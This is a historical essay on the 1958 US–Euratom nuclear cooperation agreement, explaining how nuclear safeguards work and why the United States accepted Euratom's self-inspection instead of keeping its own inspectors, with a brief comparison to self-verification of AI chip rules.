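# The 1958 US–Euratom Agreement and Regional Self-Inspection

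## Nuclear safeguards, Euratom and the IAEA in 1958

In 1958 the United States agreed with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) to supply enriched uranium for nuclear power in Euratom's six member countries: Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. The six had created Euratom by treaty the year before to develop nuclear energy together. The two sides signed a first agreement on 29 May and 18 June, and a second, Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* (1958), followed on 8 November. The United States normally kept the right to send its own inspectors to check on uranium it supplied, but in this case it left inspection to Euratom, an organisation of the countries receiving the material. This is self-inspection, in which a group's own inspectorate checks the group's members. Other governments disputed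 the arrangement for decades. It is also relevant to whether allied countries that produce advanced AI chips could check their own compliance with rules on those chips.

### How reactor fuel creates a weapons risk

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, which can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. American power reactors of the 1950s ran on uranium enriched to a few per cent, whereas a bomb typically needs around 90 per cent. A country that wanted to build a bomb from this reactor fuel would have to enrich it further in a plant of its own, and in 1958 very few countries had one.

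The more serious risk comes from the spent fuel that leaves the reactor. While the fuel burns, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can also be used in bombs. It stays in the spent fuel until a chemical plant dissolves the fuel and separates out the plutonium, a step known as reprocessing. The Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In hearings that appear in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *International Agreements for Cooperation* (1965), Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear programme, told Congress that the Yankee power reactor in Massachusetts could make more than 100 kilograms a year.

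AEC staff explained in a technical paper printed with those hearings that a government with a supplied reactor can cheat in two ways. It can remove fuel that the supplier delivered, or it can irradiate undeclared uranium in the reactor to make plutonium without the supplier's knowledge, leaving all the supplier's fuel in place. The inspector's main task at a power reactor is therefore to make sure that everything irradiated there, whatever its origin, goes on to a reprocessing plant under control. Plants that make or reprocess fuel present a different problem because the material there is loose and easy to carry off, though it is also easier to sample and analyse than an expensive finished fuel element.

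### What safeguards consist of

Safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material or equipment to a forbidden use. They can detect diversion but cannot directly stop it. They can prevent it only through a would-be diverter's fear of discovery, so the AEC staff called their effectiveness in preventing diversion ultimately a political question. According to the staff paper in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy volume, studies from before 1954 had suggested that an intensive and heavily staffed system might detect diversions of about 2 or 3 per cent of the material, roughly the accuracy of the measurements. The staff thought no system could give complete assurance.

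Safeguards work starts before a plant operates, when the inspecting authority reviews the design to see whether it will be able to track nuclear material through the building. The operator must then keep records of all nuclear material received, produced, consumed, shipped and held. Inspectors visit the site to check those records by counting fuel elements, weighing and sampling material, and checking the operator's instruments. Comparing the amount of material a facility should hold, according to its records, with the amount inspectors measure there is called material accountancy. Between visits, seals and, in later decades, cameras show whether anyone has opened a reactor or moved its fuel. They can also greatly reduce the measuring required, because an inspector who can be sure that nothing has left a building has little need to know exactly how much is in it.

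According to the AEC's 1965 description of American practice, staff in Washington first compared a country's periodic reports with the AEC's own shipping records and noted any discrepancy or unusually large processing loss. About three weeks before the visit, they asked the American embassy to notify the host government and propose an itinerary. The inspectors called on the responsible ministry or agency, reviewed the central records if the country kept any, and then visited the individual sites. Most of these were still research reactors and the plants that made their fuel.

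The AEC paper distinguishes between domestic and international control of nuclear material. A government tracking material at home is guarding against theft, probably by one employee or a handful, and can presume that the plant's management is on its side. An international inspector has to allow for the possibility that the government itself is diverting material with the help of everyone at the plant. Records are much less useful in that case, because a national authority that was diverting material could keep a false set, and presumably would have to. They regain some of their value when material crosses a border, because two governments then hold separate accounts of the same shipment.

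By that reasoning, a regional inspectorate falls somewhere between the two cases. If one member makes the fuel, another burns it and a third reprocesses it, the neighbours' records could expose a single government that cheats. That should reassure the neighbours, but it does much less to reassure an outsider who suspects the whole group or doubts that it would expose one of its own members.

### The usual American terms and two exceptions

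President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace, the American programme of nuclear assistance, in December 1953, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave it a legal basis. Agreements with individual countries followed quickly. Turkey's agreement, *Atomic energy cooperation for civil uses* (State Department, 1955), was signed and took effect on 10 June 1955. By the spring of 1958, forty-one American agreements were in force.

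The earliest agreements covered research reactors and small amounts of uranium enriched to no more than 20 per cent. According to the AEC's account in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearings, these limits were the main safeguard, since assistance on that scale had little or no military value. The recipient gave a peaceful-use guarantee that neither the supplied material nor material made from it would be used for military purposes. The United States obtained a right to observe the reactors and their fuel from time to time.

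Power reactors required stricter safeguards because of the plutonium they produced. From 1956 the United States wrote far broader rights into what it called comprehensive agreements. American inspectors could go wherever and whenever they needed to, and see any data that would help them trace the material and confirm its peaceful use. The United States could also review the design of facilities, require adequate records and approve the means of reprocessing. Its rights also covered plutonium produced in American fuel, any plutonium produced with the help of that plutonium, and so on through every later generation. A recipient could still use the material it produced, provided that the use was peaceful and the safeguards continued. Bilateral safeguards are inspection rights of this kind, which a supplier holds in a recipient country under an agreement between the two.

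The AEC openly acknowledged that it acquired these rights before it knew exactly how to exercise them. Reactors that would make large amounts of plutonium were still several years from operation, so the detailed techniques could wait if the rights were broad enough. The same reasoning made it possible to take Euratom's offer to carry out inspections seriously in 1958, even though it had no inspectors.

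Britain and Canada had better terms than Washington's other partners. In *Letter From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs*, written early in 1958 to the American embassy in London, Jandrey explained that Washington accepted guarantees from those two countries about the use of the material, while its other agreements gave it rights to inspect and verify such guarantees.

Canada gave such a guarantee in Article XI of the *Agreement for Cooperation Concerning Civil Uses of Atomic Energy* (1955). It undertook that nothing it received would go into atomic weapons, weapons research or any other military use, but the article gave the United States no right to send anyone to check. Other conditions also applied. The uranium was subject to the same 20 per cent ceiling, and Canada needed the AEC's agreement before passing any material on to a third country. The AEC also had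 first refusal on plutonium bred in American fuel if Canada wished to send it abroad. The United States gave no matching undertaking of peaceful use, and Article XIII preserved Canada's right to sell it reactor products for defence.

That last clause helps explain the leniency. Canada was a supplier to the American weapons programme, and the preamble refers to a "unique tradition of cooperation" between the two countries. Britain had tested a bomb in 1952, so inspectors would have had little reason to look for a secret British weapons effort. When the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, announced the civil agreement to the House of Commons on 15 June 1955, he also announced a second agreement on atomic information for mutual defence (Hansard, 1955). The Canadian civil agreement, listed in the Canada Treaty Series' *Atomic energy* (1957), has the same date.

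In the late 1950s the Canadian Government's *The Application of Safeguards to Nuclear Exports* described a policy, shared by Canada, Britain and the United States, of requiring safeguards on their nuclear exports for peaceful use. The three countries inspected their customers but trusted one another, and the members of Euratom wanted to know which treatment they would receive.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

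Bilateral inspection was supposed to be temporary. As early as 1956, the United States included in its agreements a clause on consulting about transferring inspection to an international body. That body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), came into existence when its Statute took effect on 29 July 1957. The Agency was open to countries of both Cold War blocs, and the Soviet Union was one of five powers whose ratifications carried special weight in bringing the Statute into force.

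Article XII of the IAEA Statute grants almost the same rights as the comprehensive American agreements. The Agency may examine designs, demand operating records and progress reports, and approve the means of reprocessing. It may also require a country to deposit any plutonium beyond what it needs for peaceful research and reactors. The Agency designates inspectors after consulting the country concerned, and they have access at all times to all places, data and persons that the task requires. They report any violation to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board of Governors, the Agency's executive body of member states. The Board calls on the offender to correct the violation and informs all members, the United Nations Security Council and the General Assembly. If the offender fails to act, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of what the country has received.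 Bilateral agreements had no such public procedure, so a supplier that discovered cheating could settle the matter quietly.

The IAEA could use these broad powers only in projects it had assisted or where governments asked it to. It would inspect American uranium in Europe only if the parties to the supply agreement requested it.

In early 1958 the Agency had no established procedure for meeting such a request. Member states that expected inspection wanted to know in detail how often inspectors would come and what they would look at, which could not be learned from broad rights in a statute. According to the IAEA, its Board did not approve even ad hoc safeguards arrangements until 1959. Officials of five exporting countries met in London in February and March of that year, and the summary of their *Five-Power Discussions* (1959) still described the Agency's general scheme as a proposal that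 its secretariat would submit in June. Seaborg later said that the first system took three years to develop, counting from the Agency's founding. That system covered only reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, a sixth of Yankee's, and provided for at most six inspections a year. The United States completed its first transfer of bilateral safeguards to the IAEA, for material in Japan, in September 1963.

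### Euratom

The Euratom Treaty, signed in Rome on 25 March 1957 together with the treaty that created the Common Market, came into force on 1 January 1958. The Euratom Commission, the new community's executive, took office that month under Louis Armand, a French engineer. Armand had been one of the "Three Wise Men" whose report on Europe's energy needs made the case for a large reactor programme.

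Energy was only part of Euratom's purpose. The six were already pooling their coal and steel, and supporters of European integration thought nuclear power was so new that governments might build the industry jointly from the start. A common authority would also place West German nuclear work inside an institution that France and the others could watch. American officials valued this highly. Jandrey thought Euratom's institutional ties were all the more important because politics on the continent were in flux and France and Germany differed in stability and economic strength. He also thought it clearly better to develop anything as sensitive as atomic energy regionally than nationally.

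The treaty gave the Commission powers to require records and send inspectors. Its drafters had borrowed partly from American domestic and bilateral controls to convince Washington that it could safely supply reactors and fuel. In early 1958, though, the Commission was a few weeks old and had no working inspectorate to exercise its legal authority over nuclear material in six countries.

### The choice in early 1958

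Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands already had their own agreements with the United States. Jandrey expected to negotiate the transfer of the rights and responsibilities under those agreements to Euratom, and someone would have to decide who would inspect.

American inspectors were the obvious candidates. They had rights on paper and some experience, mostly with small reactors. But the six Euratom countries had made it clear that they wanted the same terms as Britain, and insisting on American inspectors would tell them that the United States trusted them less. The United States had declared that it aimed to move to IAEA safeguards, and the agency had a strong Statute. But the IAEA had no system yet for applying the Statute, and its Soviet membership would give the Soviet Union a part in supervising West European industry. Euratom inspectors would suit the Europeans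 and strengthen a community that the State Department wanted to succeed, but they did not exist yet and would answer to an institution of the countries they inspected. Another option was to follow the precedent of Britain and Canada, which had given a guarantee without inspection.

The large reactors had not yet been built, so nobody needed a trained inspectorate in 1958, but Washington had to decide who would hold the right to inspect. When Jandrey wrote to London, the State Department had not yet forced a decision on this with the AEC. He told the embassy that the government would soon have to decide whether to insist on rights like those in Article XII and the existing agreements, or whether a more liberal arrangement was "not only inevitable but desirable".

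## Why Washington gave up its own inspectors

The State Department leaned towards a liberal arrangement with Euratom before it had negotiated one. In January 1956, more than a year before the Euratom Treaty, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles urged the president to support European integration in nuclear energy (Dulles 1956, *Memorandum from John Foster Dulles to Dwight D. Eisenhower*). The department still had that aim on 11 February 1958, when Jandrey wrote to the London embassy that it would deal with the six countries through Euratom rather than separately whenever it had to choose. He expected friction, because national atomic energy officials preferred their own agreements with Washington. He also expected Euratom to get broader and perhaps more liberal terms than those agreements, in line with confidential commitments that Washington had already made to the countries concerned.

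J. Robert Schaetzel, who handled atomic energy at the State Department, drafted that letter for Jandrey. In January, *Memorandum by Robert Schaetzel to Max Kohnstamm* (Schaetzel, 1958) had set out points on the planned agreement for the Euratom Commission. Kohnstamm was a close associate of Jean Monnet, the French planner behind much of the movement for European unity. Schaetzel also drafted the letter in which Dulles defended the inspection terms that May. Much of the State Department's written case therefore came from one official, who badly wanted Euratom to succeed.

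### The joint programme

On 28 January 1958 the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, and the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, recommended to Eisenhower a joint nuclear power programme with Euratom. The president approved it in principle in February. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* passed on a half-yearly progress report in which the two agencies described the plan. The plan called for American-type reactors with a total capacity of about one million kilowatts, operating by 1963. The Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which was then producing more electricity than any other reactor in the world, was rated at 60,000 kilowatts.

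The United States would sell Euratom 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 over twenty years, while a new agreement with Japan, negotiated in the same months, provided for 2,700 kilograms. Washington would also lend up to $135 million of the estimated $350 million construction cost and guarantee the price and working life of the fuel elements so that European utilities would take the risk.

Reactors on this scale would produce large amounts of plutonium. The law that Congress passed for the programme in August authorised the AEC to buy back up to 4,100 kilograms of it, according to AEC papers in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Cooperation With Euratom* (1959). That is enough for more than 600 Nagasaki-type bombs. American inspectors had no comparable experience, since up to then AEC teams had inspected the start-up and early operation of six American-built reactors abroad.

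Officers of the AEC and the State Department formed a working group with Euratom's staff and negotiated through the spring. By late May they had draft agreements under which Euratom would do the inspecting and the United States would help it build a system. The AEC's commissioners still had to accept the terms their staff had helped negotiate.

### Cole's objection

Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, tried to stop them. He had chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, and could write to the people in charge as a colleague. He wrote to Strauss on 12 May and three days later sent Eisenhower a letter marked personal and confidential. The letter to Eisenhower appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960, Western European Integration and Security*.

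Cole argued that letting Euratom inspect itself undermined the central purpose of the IAEA. He also thought the precedent could not be confined to Europe. If six European countries could inspect themselves because they had formed a regional body, the Latin Americans could set up a "Latinatom" and demand the same, and other regions could follow. His concern had some basis, because the Organization of American States was then drafting a statute for an Inter-American Nuclear Energy Commission. According to the report that Lay circulated, the commission was expected to meet in early 1959. Nobody had proposed giving it inspectors, but Latin America would soon have a regional body that could request them.

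His case was stronger because the Agency depended on suppliers to send it their customers. Outside its own projects, it could inspect only by invitation. The six countries were the most important prospective customers for American power reactors. Without them the Agency would have much less to inspect, and smaller countries could reasonably ask why they should admit inspectors whom the Europeans had refused. The AEC and the State Department knew that the Agency was weak. They warned in their progress report that it would have difficulty competing with bilateral programmes unless it could get nuclear material on better terms than countries could get directly, chiefly from the United States. American law did not allow the AEC to give it such terms.

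Others who had dealt with the Agency reached similar conclusions. Robert McKinney, a former US representative there, thought that American support for Euratom had undermined the Agency, according to the *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State* (June 1960). At a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy hearing recorded in *United States Policy Toward the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, said that both suppliers and recipients had probably given more weight to bilateral agreements than to building up the Agency. Henry Smyth, by then the American representative, testified that Washington still had to decide whether it would really use the Agency or keep working bilaterally and through regional groups.

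Cole was defending his own institution, and he had no inspection system to offer in May 1958. But the AEC had no worked-out system for large reactors either, and it had still acquired inspection rights in its own agreements. Cole's lack of inspectors was a good reason to postpone IAEA inspection but not to give up the American right to inspect, since Washington could have asked Euratom for the same rights until the Agency was ready to take over.

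### Dulles's reply

Strauss forwarded Cole's letter to Dulles on 19 May. Dulles already had a statement of his department's position prepared for the AEC, and he sent it on 23 May with a covering note. He wrote that Cole's letter did not alter his views, but that he and Strauss should discuss its points before anyone answered it.

In *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles*, Dulles had to address the political crisis in France before he discussed inspection. The French government had fallen in April, and its successor, in office since 14 May, faced agitation for an emergency government under Charles de Gaulle. Dulles wrote that the United States could proceed only on the assumption that France would honour its treaties. He saw the crisis as further evidence that Europe needed a larger political framework. He then gave four reasons for leaving inspection to Euratom.

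Dulles wrote that two months of discussion indicated that Euratom would end the negotiations if Washington insisted on its own inspection rights. He had good grounds for expecting resistance, because the six had been asking for British terms since the winter. It is less clear that they would have ended the talks, because Euratom was five months old and needed a large programme to show that it mattered. Washington was also offering credit, fuel guarantees and enriched uranium that Europe could not easily have bought elsewhere.

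The six countries had also accepted American inspection individually, and Italy's comprehensive agreement came into force during the same half-year. If the talks with Euratom had failed, Washington could have gone on supplying reactors under national agreements that included inspection rights. The threat was effective because the State Department wanted to avoid that outcome and reach an agreement with the Community. Failure would have pleased the national atomic energy officials who preferred to deal with Washington directly, and it might have left Euratom with little to do. Dulles was also in a hurry because he wanted Congress to act before its summer adjournment.

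**The Community needed equal status.** Dulles argued that Euratom could not achieve its political purpose as an inferior, and so could not accept outside inspection "at least until the major powers are also prepared to do so". The Europeans had a fair point about the major powers, since Americans shared their objection to foreign inspectors. At the 1962 hearing, Representative Craig Hosmer asked whether American leadership in peaceful nuclear energy should not exempt the United States from suspicion. Smyth called this claim to exemption "perfectly logical", though he doubted that logic would settle the matter. Hosmer also worried that IAEA inspectors might follow spent fuel into American reprocessing plants that also handled military material.

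The principle of equal status, though, would have exempted almost any country from American inspection. Japan could have made the same claim, but in the spring of 1958 it was accepting a comprehensive agreement on the ordinary terms. The AEC and the State Department told the National Security Council that they expected criticism from countries with different safeguards provisions. The case for treating Euratom differently had to rest on something other than equality.

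**The IAEA might send inspectors from the Soviet bloc.** Dulles called it politically impossible for America's principal continental allies to open a crucial part of their economies to IAEA teams. The Europeans argued that such teams would include Soviet and East European personnel. This was a serious objection in 1958. The Agency had to consult a country before designating inspectors, which gave the country some protection but not a veto. But the objection did not apply to American inspectors, so Dulles needed his first two arguments to rule out the existing practice of using them.

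The draft agreements provided for the United States to help set up Euratom's system and to satisfy itself that the system worked. Dulles thought this gave Washington the assurance it needed, and he expected that trusting Euratom with the job would encourage it to build the comprehensive accounting system its treaty required. This was a forecast, since the system did not yet exist. American inspectors could assess whether Euratom was following the material properly, rather than follow it through a plant themselves as they could under a comprehensive agreement. If dissatisfied, Washington could end the cooperative programme, but a government that had supported Euratom mainly for political reasons would hesitate a long time before doing that over a discrepancy in the accounts.

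The State Department made another argument, which Dulles did not use, in its 1960 briefing paper. It said that American bilateral safeguards had "very little validity in fact", because the United States was unable or unwilling to police them adequately. If so, Washington gave up very little in 1958 when it exchanged its inspection right for Euratom's guarantee, since it was hardly using that right.

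The admission should be treated with some caution, because the department wrote the paper to prepare for a congressional hearing on a further Euratom agreement, and criticizing American inspection helped its case. The department also claimed in the paper that it had advocated Euratom inspection from the beginning, although Jandrey had treated the choice as open in a February 1958 letter. But the AEC and the State Department had already raised a similar concern about American inspection in 1958, when they jointly called the recruitment and training of enough inspectors for a worldwide system "a formidable problem".

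If the United States was unwilling rather than unable to inspect, it could have changed its mind once the large reactors were running. Even an unused right has some value, because a government considering cheating cannot be sure that inspectors will stay away, and the supplier can later transfer the right to somebody who will use it. The briefing paper shows that American inspection in 1958 was weaker than the agreements implied. That is a good argument against treating it as the standard Euratom had to meet, but it does not show that the right to inspect was worthless.

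### From the June dispute to the November signature

The Euratom Commission signed the first agreement in Brussels on 29 May, before the disagreement in Washington became public. On 8 June newspapers reported that the AEC objected to the accord, and the next day they described a dispute over inspection. Bernard Baruch, the financier who had presented the American plan for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations in 1946, read the first report and wrote to Eisenhower on 9 June. He wanted reassurance that Euratom would not be allowed to inspect itself.

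Eisenhower replied on 13 June. The AEC's resistance had ended, at least formally, the day before, when Strauss and Dulles jointly sent him the draft agreement. He approved the programme on 17 June. The United States signed the agreement in Washington on 18 June, according to the Department of State Bulletin's *Agreement between the US Administration and the European Atomic Energy Community* (1958).

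Baruch had asked an awkward question, because the draft provided for self-inspection. However, Washington and Euratom had also agreed, in an exchange of letters, that the safeguards text provided for verification of the system's effectiveness "by mutually approved scientific methods". An American official could therefore say that Euratom would not be the only judge of its own work. The letters were probably one of the AEC's conditions for consenting, although the progress report that Lay circulated does not record who asked for them.

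Cole also obtained some changes. The Agency received the first option to buy any plutonium from the programme that the Community did not need for peaceful purposes. Euratom agreed to consult the Agency to keep the two inspection systems reasonably compatible. It also agreed that if the Agency established an international system, Euratom and the United States would consult about letting it take over. None of these changes gave the Agency a right to inspect, and the promise to consult about a transfer set no date and committed neither side to agree.

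The programme went to Congress on 23 June. In *Message from President Dwight D. Eisenhower to Congress*, Eisenhower (1958) recommended it, citing European unity, Europe's energy shortage and the benefits to industry on both sides. He affirmed American support for the IAEA but did not say who would inspect the uranium.

The congressional hearings ran from 22 July to 13 August. On 14 August, Schaetzel complained to a colleague in Europe that the "internal squabble over the safeguards issue" had been largely responsible for getting the programme to the Joint Committee late, and that the committee had then shown no interest in safeguards (*Letter From J. Robert Schaetzel*). Its members distrusted the AEC and were furious about the administration's treatment of their proposals for reactors at home. Senator Clinton Anderson doubted that the Community was financially sound and, according to Schaetzel,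 left the impression that he saw it as "a potential deadbeat".

Congress approved the first agreement on 20 August, and the negotiators then revised the draft of the second to match the new law. According to an AEC analysis printed by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the changes required Euratom to provide security for the American loan and gave the United States the equivalent of a first lien on any uranium that Euratom had not paid for. They also limited how long the AEC would buy plutonium and allowed two of the reactors to start up as late as 1965. The safeguards articles did not change. Eisenhower approved the agreement on 6 November, and the two sides signed it in Brussels two days later.

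### What trusting the allies meant

In their progress report, the AEC and the State Department justified the special arrangement by citing the six countries' NATO ties to the United States and America's traditional support for European unity. These are reasons to trust the governments, but they have no bearing on whether Euratom's inspectors would notice missing plutonium. Several motives lay behind these justifications, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

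Of the possible reasons, support for European unity has the most evidence. It appears in Dulles's memorandum of 1956, in the private letters of 1958 and in Eisenhower's message to Congress, which described the 160 million people of the six countries as crucial to the strength of the Atlantic alliance. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Joint Nuclear Power Program*, negotiated alongside the agreements, opens with the six countries' steps towards a united Europe and consistent American support for them. Dulles and Eisenhower had strongly supported supranational institutions, which have their own authority over member states. Inspection was one of the few areas where Euratom could exercise such authority from the start, and the new Commission would have lost that role if American inspectors had done the work. Support for unity also explains why Washington made the exception for Euratom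 and not for Japan, which had no comparable community to join.

The wish to bind West Germany is harder to separate from this. The imbalance between France and Germany had been one of Jandrey's reasons for favouring Euratom. Schaetzel regretted that the Joint Committee had shown no interest in what the Germans might eventually do about nuclear weapons. American inspectors with full access might have checked Germany better than a new multinational staff, but Euratom had the political advantage of putting German plants under the same rules as French and Dutch ones. A future German government would find it easier to accept inspection that did not single it out. The officials never set out this reasoning in full, but it fits Dulles's insistence on equality.

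France's weapons programme shows how limited the trust was. The French had started up a pilot enrichment plant at Saclay in December 1957 and had reportedly completed a plant for separating plutonium in May 1958. Washington asked only that American material, and whatever came from it, stay out of weapons, and did not require France to give up the bomb. A country with its own source of plutonium had little reason to divert fuel from a supplier its power stations would depend on, so a French promise about American uranium was fairly easy to believe. American fuel could still free French material for military use, but this did not trouble the Joint Committee. Schaetzel reported that most of its members, talking off the record, thought they would be building weapons too if they were French.

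Commercial motives explain the agreement's financial terms better than its inspection terms. No country announced a new export sale of a power reactor in the first half of 1958. In Italy, three British firms were bidding against six American ones for the SENN plant, and a British consortium expected to build another. In April the president of Westinghouse complained to Strauss and Eisenhower that Britain was subsidising its reactors and that his company would need a subsidy to establish itself on the continent. The joint programme's credit and fuel guarantees met much of that demand. The AEC also hoped that building intermediate designs in Europe, where electricity cost more, would advance American technology at the lowest cost to the government.

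British reactors were also attractive because they ran on natural uranium, and the progress report acknowledged that other countries might be reluctant to depend on fuel available only from the United States. American inspectors would have added to that dependence. This may have made officials more willing to compromise, but exports do not appear in any of the surviving arguments for Euratom inspection, and the dispute in Washington was about the Community and the IAEA.

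The programme soon fell far short of its plans. By June 1960 the energy shortage that had made it urgent was over, and the first invitation to European utilities had produced only one firm proposal, for SENN. The AEC closed the 1963 phase with that single plant. By then, France and Euratom were disputing whether France could still make its own agreements with the United States, which said it would supply the French project in question either way. Euratom still kept its role as inspector. An additional agreement, signed on 11 June 1960, supplied material for work outside the joint programme, mostly in Italy's national programme, and the United States again relied on Euratom to inspect it.

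## What the agreement required and how Euratom inspected

The signed agreement had to spend thirty days before the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, and it came into force in February 1959 with a twenty-five-year term. Most of its sixteen articles deal with money, fuel, research and patents. The inspection terms fill two articles and a short annex.

### The money and the uranium

The agreement kept the plan for about one million kilowatts of reactors by the end of 1963 and up to $135 million in American credit. According to the text Euratom issued, European utilities and lenders were to provide about $215 million more. The United States would lend to Euratom, which would then lend the money to the utilities. Each side also expected to spend about $50 million on joint research in the first five years.

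The United States took on much of the risk that the fuel would underperform. The Department of State Bulletin's *Memorandum of Understanding regarding the proposed Joint Nuclear Power Programme* (1958) gives two alternative standards for the fuel guarantee. Under one, fuel elements would last an average of 10,000 megawatt-days per tonne of uranium and would cost $100 per kilogram of uranium to make with stainless steel cladding, or $140 with zirconium. If the elements failed early, the AEC would adjust the utility's charges.

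The 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 that the AEC would sell was a net figure, so uranium-235 that Euratom sold back, returned or passed on with American approval did not count towards it. If Euratom bought 1,000 kilograms in fresh fuel and sent 600 back in spent fuel, it had used only 400 kilograms of its allowance. The figure also covered only the uranium-235 in the fuel. At 3 per cent enrichment, 30,000 kilograms would be spread through a thousand tonnes of uranium, all of which inspectors would have to follow through factories, reactors and stores.

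Fuel for power stations could be enriched up to 20 per cent. The AEC could also choose to supply uranium enriched up to 90 per cent for research and test reactors, provided that each reactor could run on no more than 8 kilograms of uranium-235. These quantities were small, but a government could use such material in a bomb without enriching it further.

### Euratom's guarantees and duties

In Article XI the Community guaranteed that nobody would use the American material or equipment for atomic weapons, for research on them or for any other military purpose, which ruled out uses such as a submarine reactor. The guarantee also covered anything recovered from the American material or produced with it, including plutonium. Euratom could move the material freely among its six members but needed American approval to send it outside the Community. The Community's fourth guarantee was that it would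 set up and maintain a "mutually satisfactory" system of safeguards.

Article XII made the Community responsible for running that system, and Annex B listed five things the Euratom Commission had to do.

The Commission had to examine and approve the design of any plant or equipment that came from the United States or used American nuclear material or material produced with it. It had to satisfy itself that the design would serve no military purpose and that an inspector could apply safeguards there. It also had to require operators to keep records accounting for their nuclear material and to submit progress reports.

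The Commission's fourth duty was to require operators to deposit material not in use in Euratom facilities, under continuing safeguards, unless they transferred it elsewhere as the agreement allowed. Without such a rule, a country could lawfully build up a stock of separated plutonium and later seize it for weapons, even if all the records were accurate.

Finally, the Commission had to create an inspectorate with access at all times to the places, data and people it needed to account for the material. The inspectors had to make independent measurements. An inspector who only audits the books relies on the operator's scales and laboratory, so a plant could deceive him with false records and instruments.

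The two sides understood these principles to be compatible with Article XII of the IAEA Statute and the comprehensive American agreements. This was a fair description of the inspector's powers. The main change was that the Euratom Commission held powers that the United States held elsewhere.

The United States did lose one power under the Euratom agreement, the right to approve the means of reprocessing. The agreement required only that nobody alter the spent fuel elements before they reached the AEC "or other facilities", and it gave the United States no say in choosing those facilities.

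### What Washington kept

The United States agreed to help Euratom set up and then run its system. The two sides promised to consult often and exchange visits, so that both could be sure the system worked and their standards of material accounting stayed reasonably comparable. Continued cooperation depended on Euratom maintaining a satisfactory and effective system that followed Annex B.

Unlike Canada and Britain, Euratom had to back its guarantee with inspections, and American officials had a recognised reason to ask how it carried them out. They could study its procedures, compare its accounts with the AEC's shipping records and question its inspectors, so incompetence would have been hard to hide for long.

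American officials would have found it harder to discover that a competent inspectorate was protecting a member government. The agreement set no number of visits and gave Americans no right to enter a European plant whenever they chose. It also did not expressly oblige Euratom to tell Washington when its inspectors found a violation. American officials would have had to learn of it through the consultations, which depended on what Euratom was willing to tell them.

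Ending the cooperative programme would also have punished all six countries for one country's conduct. The contracts would oblige Euratom to return uranium if it defaulted on payment, but the agreement did not require it to return uranium after a breach of the peaceful-use guarantee.

The reprocessing arrangements gave the United States another check, although the safeguards articles do not mention it. The AEC offered to reprocess the programme's spent fuel at American domestic prices and return the recovered material. When a utility accepted, the AEC could measure in its own plant what had come out of a European reactor. Utilities had few alternatives in the early 1960s because the Community's own plants handled French natural uranium fuel. But the AEC could withdraw the service on twelve months' notice, and Eurochemic, a company set up under the European Nuclear Energy Agency, was going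 to build a plant at Mol in Belgium that could take slightly enriched fuel.

On paper, the agreement provided for indirect verification. The United States could judge Euratom's inspectorate but had to trust its findings about any particular plant. In practice, the extent of verification depended on how often American officials visited and what they asked to see.

### The Euratom Treaty's own rules

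Euratom could inspect without the American agreement because Chapter VII of its own treaty already gave the Commission authority over civil nuclear material in the six countries, whatever the material's origin. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) contains the chapter but uses modern names for some institutions.

The treaty and the agreement applied different tests. Article 77(a) of the treaty directs the Commission to make sure that users do not divert nuclear material from the uses they have declared, but it does not require those uses to be peaceful. A French plant that declared its plutonium for weapons could therefore use it for weapons, while a power station would break the rule if it declared its fuel for electricity and then passed it to a weapons laboratory. The drafters needed this rule because France was developing a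 bomb and would not have joined a community that prohibited it from doing so.

The American agreement prohibited military use of American uranium, even if the user declared it honestly. Article 77(b) of the Euratom Treaty also requires the Commission to enforce any safeguards obligation that the Community accepts in an agreement with an outside country. Once Euratom had promised the United States that American uranium would serve no military purpose, its inspectors therefore had to enforce that promise under the treaty.

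Euratom's inspectors had to know where material came from as well as how much there was, because two identical drums of uranium in the same French store could be subject to different rules. An operator might break the agreement just by relabelling one of them.

#### From declaration to sanction

Under Article 78, operators must declare the basic technical characteristics of their plants, and the Commission must approve the techniques for reprocessing spent fuel. Article 79 requires operating records and extends the requirement to transport. Article 80 lets the Commission order operators to deposit surplus material in stores it can supervise, but the Commission must return the material as soon as they ask.

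Annex B went further than the treaty on two of these points. The treaty requires operators only to declare a plant's design, whereas the agreement required the Commission to approve it. The treaty also says that the Commission "may" demand the deposit of surplus material, while the agreement required it to do so. Plants that used American material were therefore subject to somewhat stricter rules than other plants.

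The Commission recruits its own inspectors. It must consult a member state before sending an inspector there for the first time, and that consultation covers all his later visits. National officials may go with him but may not delay or obstruct him. If someone refuses him entry, the Commission applies to the president of the Court of Justice, who must decide within three days whether to compel the inspection. In urgent cases the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards.

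When inspectors find an infringement, the Commission can set the member state a deadline for ending it. If the state misses the deadline, the Commission or another member concerned can take it directly to the court. Against the operator, Article 83 provides four sanctions:

- a warning;
- the loss of financial or technical assistance;
- up to four months under an administrator chosen jointly by the Commission and the state;
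- the withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

An appeal suspends the sanction unless the court orders immediate enforcement. *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)* describes the rights to inspect, to bring fast-track proceedings against states and to punish operators as extraordinary supranational powers. The IAEA could report a government to the Security Council but could not fine, close or take over a company, or get a court order against one. Euratom could at least replace a company's management temporarily, so it could respond to a missing drum of uranium without treating the loss as an international crisis.

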